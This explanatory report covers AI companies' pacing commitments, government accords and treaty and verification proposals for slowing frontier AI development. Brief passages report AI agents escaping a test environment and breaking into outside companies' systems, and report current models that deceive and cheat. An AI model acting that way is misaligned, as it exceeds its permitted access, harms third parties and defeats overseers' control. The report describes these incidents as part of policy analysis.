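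Those profits depend on civilian customers, which the bomb never had. The first nuclear power station opened six years after Hiroshima, whereas hundreds of millions of people were using AI before governments began to compare it with a weapon. Any halt would therefore disrupt ordinary business. It would also be hard to verify for the same reason that simple inspection was inadequate in 1946, when the same plants could serve power stations and bombs. AI Frontiers argues that a ban on superintelligence alone would do little economic harm, because no economy depends on it yet. But developers may reach superintelligence by improving the models they already sell, and nobody has agreed on where the ban would begin.

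The wartime scientists knew they had succeeded when the first test bomb exploded on 16 July 1945. AGI has no comparable test. The commission defined AGI as AI "as good as or better than" humans in every kind of thinking, but then added that it would surpass the sharpest minds at every task, which is a much higher standard. Officials running the proposed programme could not have told from this definition when to stop.

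Anthropic itself says that the word "race" wrongly suggests a finish line, after which one side has won for good. In a contest with no end, each side can respond to the other's moves for years, and restraint is easier to sustain than in a race for a single prize. Yet the same paper describes a chance to "lock in" a lead, and expects better AI to help its owner build better AI still. If that process ran fast enough, it would create a finish line at the point where a rival could no longer catch up. The leader would reach that point by letting AI take over more and more of the research, and would therefore have less direct control over what it was building than the designers of the atomic bomb had.

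## AI companies and the question of slowing down, 2018–2026

Companies that build frontier AI, the most capable models at a given time, have promised since 2018 to hold back in certain circumstances. Each company decided for itself when its promise applied, and no promise bound a competitor. In 2026 more than a thousand of the companies' employees, and then several of their leaders, called for a way to slow down together. They call this pacing, deliberately developing frontier AI more slowly than is technically possible, without necessarily stopping.

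### Early promises, 2018–2023

OpenAI's charter of April 2018 contains the oldest of these promises. OpenAI would stop competing with another project and start helping it if that project shared OpenAI's values, took safety seriously and came close to building AGI first. The charter gives "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as an example of a trigger. Merging two competitors near the end of a race would relieve the pressure to cut corners when doing so is most dangerous. But OpenAI itself would judge whether a rival was close enough and careful enough to deserve help. It has continued to compete with Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021 with safety as its stated purpose.

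In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. The signatories wanted a public pause that outsiders could verify, and a government moratorium if the companies refused. More than 30,000 people signed, but no leading company stopped. Elon Musk, one of the best-known signatories, started the AI company xAI that year.

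Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 sorted models into levels by how dangerous they could be and set out the safeguards each level required. Anthropic promised that, whatever other companies did, it would pause training if its models were about to reach a level it lacked the safeguards for, and wait until those safeguards were ready. The policy made an exception for an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a catastrophe was imminent. The promise resembled pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where a firm advances only as fast as safety allows.

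### Anthropic drops its promise to pause alone

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with a version that dropped this promise. The new version separated the precautions Anthropic would take regardless of what its rivals did from those it thought the whole industry should adopt. It also committed the company to publishing regular risk reports. Anthropic would now delay development only if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

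The main reason was competition. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others carried on with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that one-sided commitments made little sense while competitors were moving so fast. The company had also hoped its policy would encourage governments to write similar rules, but the US government had become more interested in winning the AI race than in regulation.

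The new condition has some merit, because a pause by a company in third place does not slow the frontier, whereas a pause by the leader does, at least until another company passes it. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, too, only the winner's precautions affect the chance of disaster. But the old promise was valuable because Anthropic made it without knowing what it would have to give up to keep it. After the company withdrew that promise under competitive pressure, rivals had less reason to rely on any later promise to hold back.

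### "Pacing the Frontier"

Anthropic returned to the subject on 4 June, this time proposing that companies slow down together. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), it wrote that the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" frontier development, and promised to help build the systems that would make a slowdown credible. Anthropic was concerned about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do a growing share of the work of building their successors. Claude was already writing more than 80 per cent of the company's code. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reports doubts about how close this danger was.

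OpenAI had published its own view a day earlier, saying that democratic governments should make the rules and that no single laboratory or interest group should decide the pace of innovation. The two companies therefore disagreed more about who should take the initiative in slowing AI down than about whether anyone should be able to do so.

In July OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had escaped their test environment and broken into other companies' systems. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). He also said the industry might have to pace development to give society time to protect itself.

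A week after the disclosure, on 28 July, employees of the leading companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that the world lacked the means to deliberately slow progress across the whole frontier, and asked the US government to back international work on "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not ask any company to slow down yet (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that they did not want a pause but wanted the option of one later.

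The signatories were unusually senior. They included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive; Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist; Shengjia Zhao, Meta's chief scientist; and Anca Dragan, who leads safety and alignment work at Google DeepMind. A copy of the list made that day shows 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*). The total in early August was 1,324 (Willison, 2026). Altman said OpenAI had helped to shape the wording.

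The signatories said that "intense competitive pressure" kept any company from slowing down alone. Alex Zhao, a research scientist at OpenAI, compared the race to the Manhattan Project and warned that governments afraid of falling behind might tolerate catastrophic risks. The scientists at Los Alamos made no equivalent statement; the nearest was Szilard's petition from Chicago in July 1945.

But the AI employees who signed this statement asked for less than Szilard had. He wanted the president to refrain from a particular act, while they wanted help to build tools that somebody might use one day. Signing required no sacrifice and committed nobody to anything, so although the statement is good evidence that they were worried, we can infer little from it about how much they would give up.

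Some companies did announce their own limits over the next few weeks. In August OpenAI said it would slow development of its newest model, Astra, because of cybersecurity concerns. On 2 September news outlets reported that Anthropic had paused part of its training. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes Pachocki as writing that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed "for much longer". He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until the companies agreed on shared safety standards.

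### Amodei's plan

On 12 September, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), an essay calling for the industry to slow down. An Anthropic researcher had publicly resigned earlier that week, warning about where AI was heading. Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. First, he wrote that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. Second, the July incident had convinced him that more capable agents with similar faults could do catastrophic damage within 6 to 12 months.

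He had not supported a pause in 2023, when he thought companies would have had little use for the extra time. He wrote that studying the models of that period for signs of dangerous behaviour was like trying to learn about human psychology from bacteria, but that current models could deceive and cheat, so researchers could now learn a great deal from them.

His plan had three steps:

1. Each company would give outside evaluators the same sort of access as its employees, so that they could check its training methods as well as its finished models. Bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks in the same way. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
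2. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. They would need help from governments, since some kinds of coordination between rivals are legally difficult.
3. Democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

The other steps depend on verification, which the evaluators would provide. With daily access to a laboratory, they could spot a secret acceleration long before the laboratory's next product appeared. But the first step does not limit anyone's speed, and verification alone would not get the companies out of a prisoner's dilemma.

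Amodei also said that any slowdown by the democracies alone would be "limited by the lead that U.S. companies have" over authoritarian states, mainly China (quoted in Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). If they slowed down more than that, he argued, Chinese projects would pull ahead and endanger national security.

By his own figures, this limit is tight. He wrote in September that "even an extra year or two" before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger. In November he said that American companies were rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. American companies could therefore use up their entire lead and gain at most one year, the shortest period he had mentioned. To gain more time, they would need an agreement with China or a larger lead, unless Chinese companies also slowed down because they had fewer new American models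 to copy.

Other company leaders responded within hours. Musk, whose AI business was by then part of SpaceX, wrote "Dario is right". He had signed the 2023 letter but had not joined the industry's later calls for a slowdown. Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and said that OpenAI would also admit outside evaluators. Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, said the direction was correct but the details needed working through. Berkowitz noted that the leaders had not yet shown that they agreed on what "slow" meant.

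### Sacks's challenge and the charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, who had led the Trump administration's AI policy, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt by established companies to get rules that protect them from competitors. He also suggested it might be a ploy for the approaching congressional elections.

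It was fair to challenge the companies to stop on their own, since they had just described the danger as urgent and no law required them to train the next model. But the challenge was a poor test of their motives, because a company that sincerely feared losing to less careful rivals would refuse to stop alone, and so would one that only wanted favourable regulation. A better test is whether a company takes the steps it can take alone without falling far behind, and accepts rules that would bind it as well as its rivals.

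Chamath Palihapitiya, a venture capitalist, made the charge more specific, saying that Amodei was making a case for stopping open source and concentrating power "with Anthropic" (quoted in Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*). Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that a commercial race could make AI more dangerous, but asked why one of the competitors should set the pace. Anthropic was ahead at the time and was about to sell shares to the public. A limit on the pace of development that began then would have tended to preserve its lead.

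Some evidence suggests that the companies' support for pacing was not purely self-interested. Anthropic's head of public policy asked for a national testing law that would let the government block unsafe models, including Anthropic's. Altman, Musk and Hassabis all endorsed pacing even though their companies might have been stuck behind Anthropic. But all four companies would benefit from rules that kept out newcomers, and Anthropic was paying Musk's company for data centre capacity. Robert O'Callahan, a programmer who signed the July statement, wrote in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* (2026) that everyone he knew who had signed was sincere. That may well be true, but a sincere proposal can still favour the company that makes it, so the details of any law matter more than its supporters' motives.

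Other critics rejected Amodei's account of China. Sacks and several investors said that a slowdown would let adversaries catch up. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepted that the United States could not simply stop while China continued, but considered the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". He asked how a small advantage in AI models would turn into military domination when manufacturing, energy and alliances also count. He also asked why the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to outweigh all of those. Amodei's ceiling on pacing depends on the answers, because a country could slow down for longer if losing its lead for a few months would do little harm.

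### The White House accord

The US government had already shown that it could slow the sale of AI models, though not necessarily their development. During the summer it had used export controls to force Anthropic to suspend two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for several weeks. It had also made OpenAI postpone the full launch of GPT-5.6. Nolan describes these restrictions as having few rules and little transparency.

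President Trump preferred a voluntary approach to safety. On 29 September he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the leaders of six companies: Amodei, Musk, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Sundar Pichai of Google, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. "Super Intelligence" is Trump's new name for AI in general, and he ordered federal agencies to adopt it the same day. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control.

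| Layer | Who is responsible | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | The company | Monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and in use; prevent them from hacking other systems |
| Internal checks | A team within the company | Confirm that the controls work and that staff fix any problems |
| External audit | An independent auditor or evaluator | Assess whether the controls work |
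| Board oversight | An independent committee of directors | Receive reports from the other three and make sure that problems are fixed |

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards. The accord allowed for these measures to become law later, but it created no new legal duties, penalties or limits on the pace of development. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves. Gan expects that the accord will not slow the race, because it leaves the companies this freedom.

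A company that already has outside auditors would find it easier to prove later that it was keeping to an agreed pace. But under the accord the auditors report to the company's own board, so a rival learns nothing from them unless the company publishes the findings. The auditors would have to report more widely to provide the assurance required in a stag hunt.

Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start", while Sacks treated it as proof that the companies were taking responsibility for safety. On the same day, OpenAI introduced products intended to let AI work more independently, including a personal assistant. During the launch, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began breaking into outside systems.

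### Talks with China

Amodei's third step depended on the US and Chinese governments. When President Xi made a state visit to the United States in September, the White House announced a dialogue between the two countries on AI and a hotline for reporting AI incidents. A hotline could stop one government from mistaking an accident for an attack, but it does not limit what either country builds.

Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while the Chinese account said AI should remain "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). According to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026), the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in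 military decisions made with AI. That agreement did not appear in any written statement released after the talks.

Even if put in writing, a promise about military decisions would be hard to verify. Satellite images can show how many missile silos a country has, but not whether an officer considered a target or merely approved a computer's choice. The promise would also restrict how armies use AI but wouldn't slow the companies that develop it. Still, the two governments have begun to talk about AI without first settling who is ahead, which the Americans and Soviets never managed in the Baruch Plan negotiations.

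### Anthropic's steps in November

On 30 November Amodei published a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which proposed a law and partly answered Sacks. He still called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". He asked Congress for risk assessments, mandatory testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and the power to block models whose capabilities had outgrown their safeguards. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, the rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so they would not burden small firms that pose no comparable danger. That makes the charge of regulatory capture harder to sustain, though a start-up that neared the frontier would also come under the rules.

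Anthropic had also taken several steps on its own. It had postponed pretraining, the first stage in building a model, from November until at least January to improve its next model's security and alignment. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that no particular incident caused the delay. The company was moving more than 100 technical staff, including several of its most senior capabilities specialists, to safety and security work. It had also paused the general release of new frontier models until it could better detect misuse.

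A release pause protects the public from a dangerous product, but the company can still use the product internally to build the next one. Anthropic's waiting period restricts this internal use. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use that model in research on making future models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days at first.

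Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, thought the 14-day wait absurdly short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposed that Anthropic would lose control after six more generations of Claude. Six 14-day waits would then postpone the disaster by only 84 days, even if all progress stopped during each wait.

The real delay would be much shorter, because researchers can keep using the previous model. Suppose that each new model makes research 20 per cent faster than the last one did. In 14 days with the old model, researchers do as much as they would have done in 11.7 days with the new one, so the wait delays them by only 2.3 days. A 90-day wait would delay them by 15 days. If each model instead doubled the speed of research, a 14-day wait would delay them by a week and a 90-day wait by 45 days. The rule would therefore slow research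 least now and more as AI contributed more to its own improvement, provided that companies followed it.

Häggström believes Anthropic should stop unilaterally and use the shock to alert the public. The writer Scott Alexander has argued against this, and others have defended it. Gan's model somewhat supports acting alone, though the benefit depends on how rivals respond.

Anthropic's shares rose by 15.9 per cent on the day it announced a six-week training delay, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Other news may have contributed, and a six-week delay costs much less than an indefinite pause. But the rise is hard to reconcile with the idea that financial markets make any restraint impossible.

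### Has any company slowed down?

The autumn's releases do not show a slowdown. OpenAI had said in August that it would slow work on Astra, but by 17 November the research group Epoch AI had published tests of a version called GPT-6.2 Astra. Anthropic, which had reportedly paused part of its training at the start of September, introduced Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November. In a test made up of real freelance projects, it completed 41.3 per cent to a professional standard, about twice the share Claude Opus 5.5 had completed. When researchers introduced the test in October 2025, the best system completed 2.5 per cent.

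The other two leaders who had endorsed Amodei's essay also continued to develop more advanced models. On 10 November Musk predicted that his next model, Grok 5, would overtake Opus 5.5 within two or three months. Constantin observes that Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for the latest advance in its Gemini models the day before Amodei asked Congress to limit the speed of self-improvement.

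Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned capital spending of up to about $740 billion for 2026, according to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026), up from about $410 billion the year before. Anthropic raised $81 billion by selling shares to the public in November. Altman said OpenAI would delay its own public share sale until it could "make confident safety decisions", but the company was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the same time.

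Neither releases nor spending directly measures the pace of development. A model released in November may have finished most of its training before the September essay. Companies order data centres years ahead and use them to serve customers as well as to train new models. A company might also have moved more slowly than it otherwise would have, which outsiders could not see from its products.

METR, a research organisation that Anthropic invited to examine its internal data and interview its staff, came closer to a direct measurement. It estimated in the autumn that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because AI was helping with the work. The estimate predates Anthropic's announcement of the delay in pretraining, so it does not show what the delay will achieve. However, even if Anthropic made no progress during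 the six-week delay, the other 46 weeks of a year at double speed would produce as much progress as 92 weeks at the old speed.

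## Proposed ways to slow or coordinate AI development

When Anthropic postponed training its next model in November 2026, its rivals were free to continue. Most proposals for slowing AI development try to avoid this problem by binding several companies or countries at once. Some would need only a contract between a few laboratories, while the most ambitious would have governments register nearly all the world's AI chips. Another proposal relies on the threat of sabotage and needs no agreement.

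### Coordinated pausing

Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, proposed in 2023 that AI companies stop together whenever one of them finds a sufficiently dangerous ability in a model, such as the ability to help develop biological weapons. Their scheme has five steps:

1. Developers or outside experts test each frontier model for dangerous abilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it and stops developing and releasing similar models.
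3. The other developers learn of the failure and pause their own work on similar models.
4. The developer contains the model, finds out why it failed and adds safeguards.
5. Work resumes once the models meet a safety standard, which could be stricter than the one that triggered the pause.

Under a scheme that requires a company and its rivals to pause when the company's model fails a test, the company loses less by admitting the failure. Each company also has a reason to share safety methods, because a competitor's failure would halt its own work. The escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026 could have triggered such a pause at OpenAI and its rivals.

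Alaga and Schuett describe four ways AI companies could coordinate a pause. The companies could pause voluntarily under public pressure, sign a contract with penalties, hire the same auditor, or pause because the law requires it. Alaga and Schuett think legislation should come eventually but find the shared auditor especially promising in the meantime. This auditor would test every company's models and tell the other companies when a model failed, whereas auditors under the White House accord report to the company's own board.

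A company could cheat by hiding a failed test or by training its model to pass the tests it expects. Secret tests and whistleblower protections would expose some cheating, but the penalty also has to be large. If breaking a pause would earn a company $2 billion and the auditor had a 50% chance of catching the violation, a fine of less than $4 billion would not deter the company.

Deciding what should trigger a pause is harder. In a survey of 51 experts that Alaga and Schuett cite, 93 per cent agreed that laboratories should pause if they detect sufficiently dangerous abilities, but Alaga and Schuett leave the definition of "sufficiently" to later research. A vague threshold would invite abuse, since a company that had fallen behind could call for a pause to catch up, and a leader could call for one to hold back a rival. An independent auditor who published the results would make such abuse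 more difficult.

### The legislators' framework and competition law

On 3 September 2026, five state legislators from New York, Illinois and California who had sponsored AI safety laws called on all frontier laboratories to set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*). The companies would negotiate the framework jointly, and third parties would verify that they kept to it. The legislators wanted the companies to cooperate until progress on safety had clearly overtaken the race for more capable models. They did not propose a speed limit, a trigger or a penalty, so the companies would have to settle the most contentious questions.

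Such a deal might be illegal. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition. If rivals agree to delay better products, customers lose the earlier access that competition would have given them. Alaga and Schuett warn that American courts may not accept the public benefit as a defence. The Supreme Court rejected a similar defence in 1978, when an engineers' society argued that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe work. The Court did not accept that competition itself was the danger, and advocates of pacing would have to make a similar argument.

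European law has been more flexible. In 1999 the European Commission allowed manufacturers to agree to stop making the least energy-efficient washing machines, partly because of the environmental benefits. But those companies could still compete to make better machines, while a pacing agreement would restrict improvement.

Alaga and Schuett suggest that companies could make separate promises without discussing them, or communicate only through an auditor. Separate promises are weaker, as Anthropic showed when it dropped its promise to pause on its own. If companies communicated through an auditor, a court might still find that they had reached an agreement. A law that required the slowdown or exempted it from antitrust law would be safer. But the legislators appealed to the companies because they expected AI to advance faster than governments could act.

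### A draft treaty

An agreement among American companies would leave China free to continue. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) reports that when US Vice President JD Vance was asked about pausing dangerous AI development, he said he did not know, because China might not pause too.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit. It is meant to halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, until researchers know how to build it safely. People could continue to use existing AI systems.

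The draft would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations (a one followed by 24 zeros). American and Chinese inspectors would have to approve any run between 10²² and 10²⁴, and smaller runs would need no permission. Further training of existing models would have a separate limit of 10²³. The main cap is low enough that it would have ruled out DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, which took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train. Scher and colleagues chose a cap below the level they considered dangerous, to leave room for error and better algorithms.

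Countries would have 120 days to move all large groups of AI chips into registered facilities. A group counts as large if it has more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Private owners could keep their chips, but governments would update the register every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. Only members could buy AI chips or the machines that make them, which would give smaller countries a reason to join.

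The United States and China would run the treaty together and make decisions by consensus, so either country could block an inspection of its own territory. This power is similar to the veto that Baruch wanted to remove in 1946. Scher and colleagues rely on each country's spies and satellites to make up for blocked inspections, and treaty staff would pass everything they learned to both governments. If the two countries agreed to inspect a suspicious site, its host would have 24 hours to let the inspectors in.

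Members would normally respond to violations with diplomacy and sanctions. As a last resort they could sabotage, seize or bomb AI hardware, even in countries that had never signed, and other members would promise not to retaliate. A country that withdrew would have to give a year's notice and surrender or disable its large chip clusters.

A government planning a breakout would probably not give that notice. On Scher and colleagues' assumptions about chip speed, a data centre with 100,000 H100s could finish a run of 10²⁷ operations, a thousand times the cap, in about four months. Baruch expected a country that seized an atomic plant to need up to a year. Destroying the world's AI chips and the factories that make them might lengthen the warning to a decade or more, but Scher and colleagues preferred to keep the benefits of existing AI. Their treaty therefore depends on other members being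 ready to act within weeks.

Scher and colleagues also acknowledge that governments could abuse the power to track chips and researchers, but they reply that superintelligence would concentrate power far more, perhaps in the hands of fewer than ten people. That reply is convincing only to someone who thinks superintelligence is likely to arrive soon without a treaty. They concede that neither government was worried enough to sign one in 2025, so they suggest starting with transparency measures and adding restrictions in stages.

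### From chip factory to data centre

Verification is easiest where chips are made. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, note that TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three firms make the high-speed memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing circuits. Inspectors could count new chips at these factories and follow them to registered data centres. If this tracking failed, governments could halt production at a few sites.

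Finding chips that companies have already sold is much harder. Koopmanschap and Barten cite work by Epoch AI, which has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to their owners but has located only about 15 per cent of the total in its survey of the largest data centres. Many of the 4.5 million chips not yet traced to an owner probably could be, but perhaps a million would still be unaccounted for.

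Satellites can spot a large data centre by its cooling equipment, which is unusual on a building of that size. The table compares how visible a cluster would be with how quickly it could complete a run at the treaty's cap, again using Scher and colleagues' assumptions.

| Computing power, in H100s | Time to perform 10²⁴ operations | What an outsider could see |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Very large site, difficult to conceal |
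| 10,000 | 28 hours | Cooling towers or large chiller plants; power use of about 10 megawatts |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Chillers like those on hospitals and hotels |
| 100 | 4 months | Fits in a 12-metre container; ordinary air conditioning |
| 16 | 2 years | Almost nothing |

Koopmanschap and Barten cite only one test, in which a program that searched satellite images found every known data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies can probably do better, but detection would be harder if a government deliberately hid its chips. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody could rule out a hidden cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 H100 chips.

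A hidden cluster could thus exceed the treaty's cap in days or hours. But a run of 10²⁴ operations would not produce a superintelligence with today's methods, so secret projects on this scale matter mainly if they continue for a long time or if methods improve. Koopmanschap and Barten found that the proposals they reviewed set the threshold for an outright ban between 10²⁴ and 10²⁷ operations. A higher cap is easier to police because breaking it takes more chips or more time.

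### Inside the data centre

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they must find out what the chips are used for. They can measure electricity use and network traffic, since training a model usually requires much faster connections between chips than running one does. They can also ask the operator to declare each job, then rerun part of it and check that the results match. If none of this gives enough assurance, the draft treaty would require the operator to switch the chips off, which inspectors can confirm easily.

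Much of the equipment that would make inspections less intrusive is still experimental. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that it would take two to five years to develop on-chip controls that could withstand tampering by a government. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O* addresses how to record the data entering and leaving a cluster when neither side trusts the other's processors.

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes on-site inspection as an established method and location checks based on signal delay as a novel one. In a location check, a trusted server sends a message to a chip and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds must have come from less than 1,500 kilometres away. This can show that a chip is not on another continent, but not what it is computing. Governments could test the method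 while enforcing export controls, before a treaty depended on it.

Military data centres raise a long-standing conflict between transparency and security. The draft treaty would allow more automated checks and less access for foreign inspectors at sensitive sites, but a rival would most suspect cheating at those sites.

### How better algorithms weaken a computing cap

Even if everyone obeyed a cap on computing, models could continue to improve through better algorithms and training data. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Anson Ho estimates that these improvements cut the computing needed for a given level of ability about tenfold each year, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold.

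At Ho's central estimate, a training run at the cap of 10²⁴ operations would, after one year, produce a model as capable as one that takes 10²⁵ operations today, and after two years, one that takes 10²⁶. To keep models at the same level of ability, governments would have to lower the cap to 10²³ after one year and 10²² after two. By then, 16 H100s could do in about a week what takes them two years now.

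If efficiency improves by a factor of r each year, a cap of C operations will allow the same ability in t years as a cap of C × rᵗ allows today. To hold ability steady, the cap has to fall to C ÷ rᵗ by then.

| Yearly improvement | Ability allowed by a 10²⁴ cap after two years, in today's operations | Time until 10²² operations achieve what 10²⁴ do today |
|---|---|---|
| 2× | 4 × 10²⁴ | 6.6 years |
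| 10× | 10²⁶ | 2 years |
| 50× | 2.5 × 10²⁷ | 14 months |

Estimates vary widely because the evidence is poor. Scher and colleagues used a historical rate of algorithmic progress of threefold a year, which would give governments a little over four years before 10²² operations were enough. A month later, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* put the rate about 20 times higher, which would give them less than 14 months.

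Algorithmic progress might be slower under a treaty that capped the size of training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that many of the efficiency gains appear only in large runs. At a very small scale, efficiency may have improved only twentyfold in a decade, compared with thousands of times at the frontier. Some recent gains also came from distillation, in which a model is trained on the outputs of a stronger one, and under the treaty nobody would be building stronger models to copy.

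Developers can also improve a model after training it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that a model may become more capable if given more time for each question, and that adapting an existing model typically takes less than 1 per cent of the computing used to train it. The draft treaty's limit on further training would prevent only the larger adaptations.

### Restricting research

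Scher and colleagues would ban some research, including work on more efficient training methods and better AI chips. They estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical staff. Inspectors could interview these people, track their job changes and place auditors in organisations that used to do frontier research. Projects for specific purposes such as medical diagnosis could continue.

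*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests that inspectors also review the methods and data used in training on registered chips. This would keep forbidden improvements out of the largest known data centres, although it cannot reveal what happens in secret ones. To evade the restrictions, a government would then have to hide both its researchers and enough chips to use their discoveries.

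Monitoring researchers will become less effective as AI does more of their work. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, modelled what would happen if the numbers of chips and human researchers stayed fixed while AI took over more research tasks. In 49 per cent of his simulations, progress still began to accelerate in a self-sustaining way. The result depends heavily on how fast efficiency improves, and published estimates of that rate differ by a factor of ten. The model also leaves out shortages of computing power for experiments, which could slow progress.

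In August 2025, Scher and colleagues did not think existing models could clearly speed up AI research much, so their draft treaty lets people keep running them. That assumption now looks wrong, given METR's finding that AI is already speeding up Anthropic's work. If the treaty were signed now, inspectors would also need to check that nobody was using existing models for forbidden research.

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) explains why this would be much harder. A frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Its developer could promise to delete it, but other countries could not be sure that no copy remained. Barnett, who also worked on the draft treaty, argues that governments should keep chips traceable now even if they do not yet want to restrict AI. Governments could reverse some of the changes he fears, such as a refusal to admit inspectors,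 but nobody can undo the release of a dangerous model or the discovery of a better algorithm.

### Deterrence by sabotage

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, and his co-authors Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a way for states to restrain a rival without its consent. If one state seemed close to using AI to dominate its rivals, those rivals could spy on its AI project, interfere with its training runs, launch cyberattacks on it and, if necessary, bomb its data centres. Knowing this, no state would expect a bid for dominance to succeed. The three called this arrangement "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and thought that the great powers were already close to it.

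The threat of sabotage makes racing less rewarding, while other proposals try to make restraint safer. Suppose a state would gain 100 units from dominance, lose 20 if its attempt were sabotaged, and get nothing if it did not try. If the chance of sabotage is p, the expected value of trying is 100(1 − p) − 20p = 100 − 120p. This is negative only if p is above 83 per cent, so the threat deters the state only if it is fairly sure that its rivals would notice the project and stop it. If the state would lose 100 units from sabotage, anything above 50 per cent would be enough, but a threat that severe is more likely to start a war.

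Detection is a serious weakness of the plan. The decisive advance might be an algorithm, which satellites cannot detect, and a state that misjudged its rival could attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one. Supporters can answer that large AI projects are hard to keep secret because they employ many people. But fear of sabotage would encourage states to scatter and hide their chips, making verification harder.

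Attacks on data centres could escalate because the same data centres may serve banks and hospitals, and the victim might treat an attack as the start of a war. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang suggest building data centres away from cities and making clear in advance how states would respond. States could also start with covert interference, which would be less provocative, but the developer could probably restart from a saved copy and lose only a few weeks.

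Timing may be the hardest problem. AI improves gradually, so there is no obvious moment when a commercial project becomes a bid for dominance. A state that acts early would be attacking another country's ordinary business, but if it waits too long, the finished model may already be stored elsewhere. Barnett notes that the files for leading open models take up only about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive.

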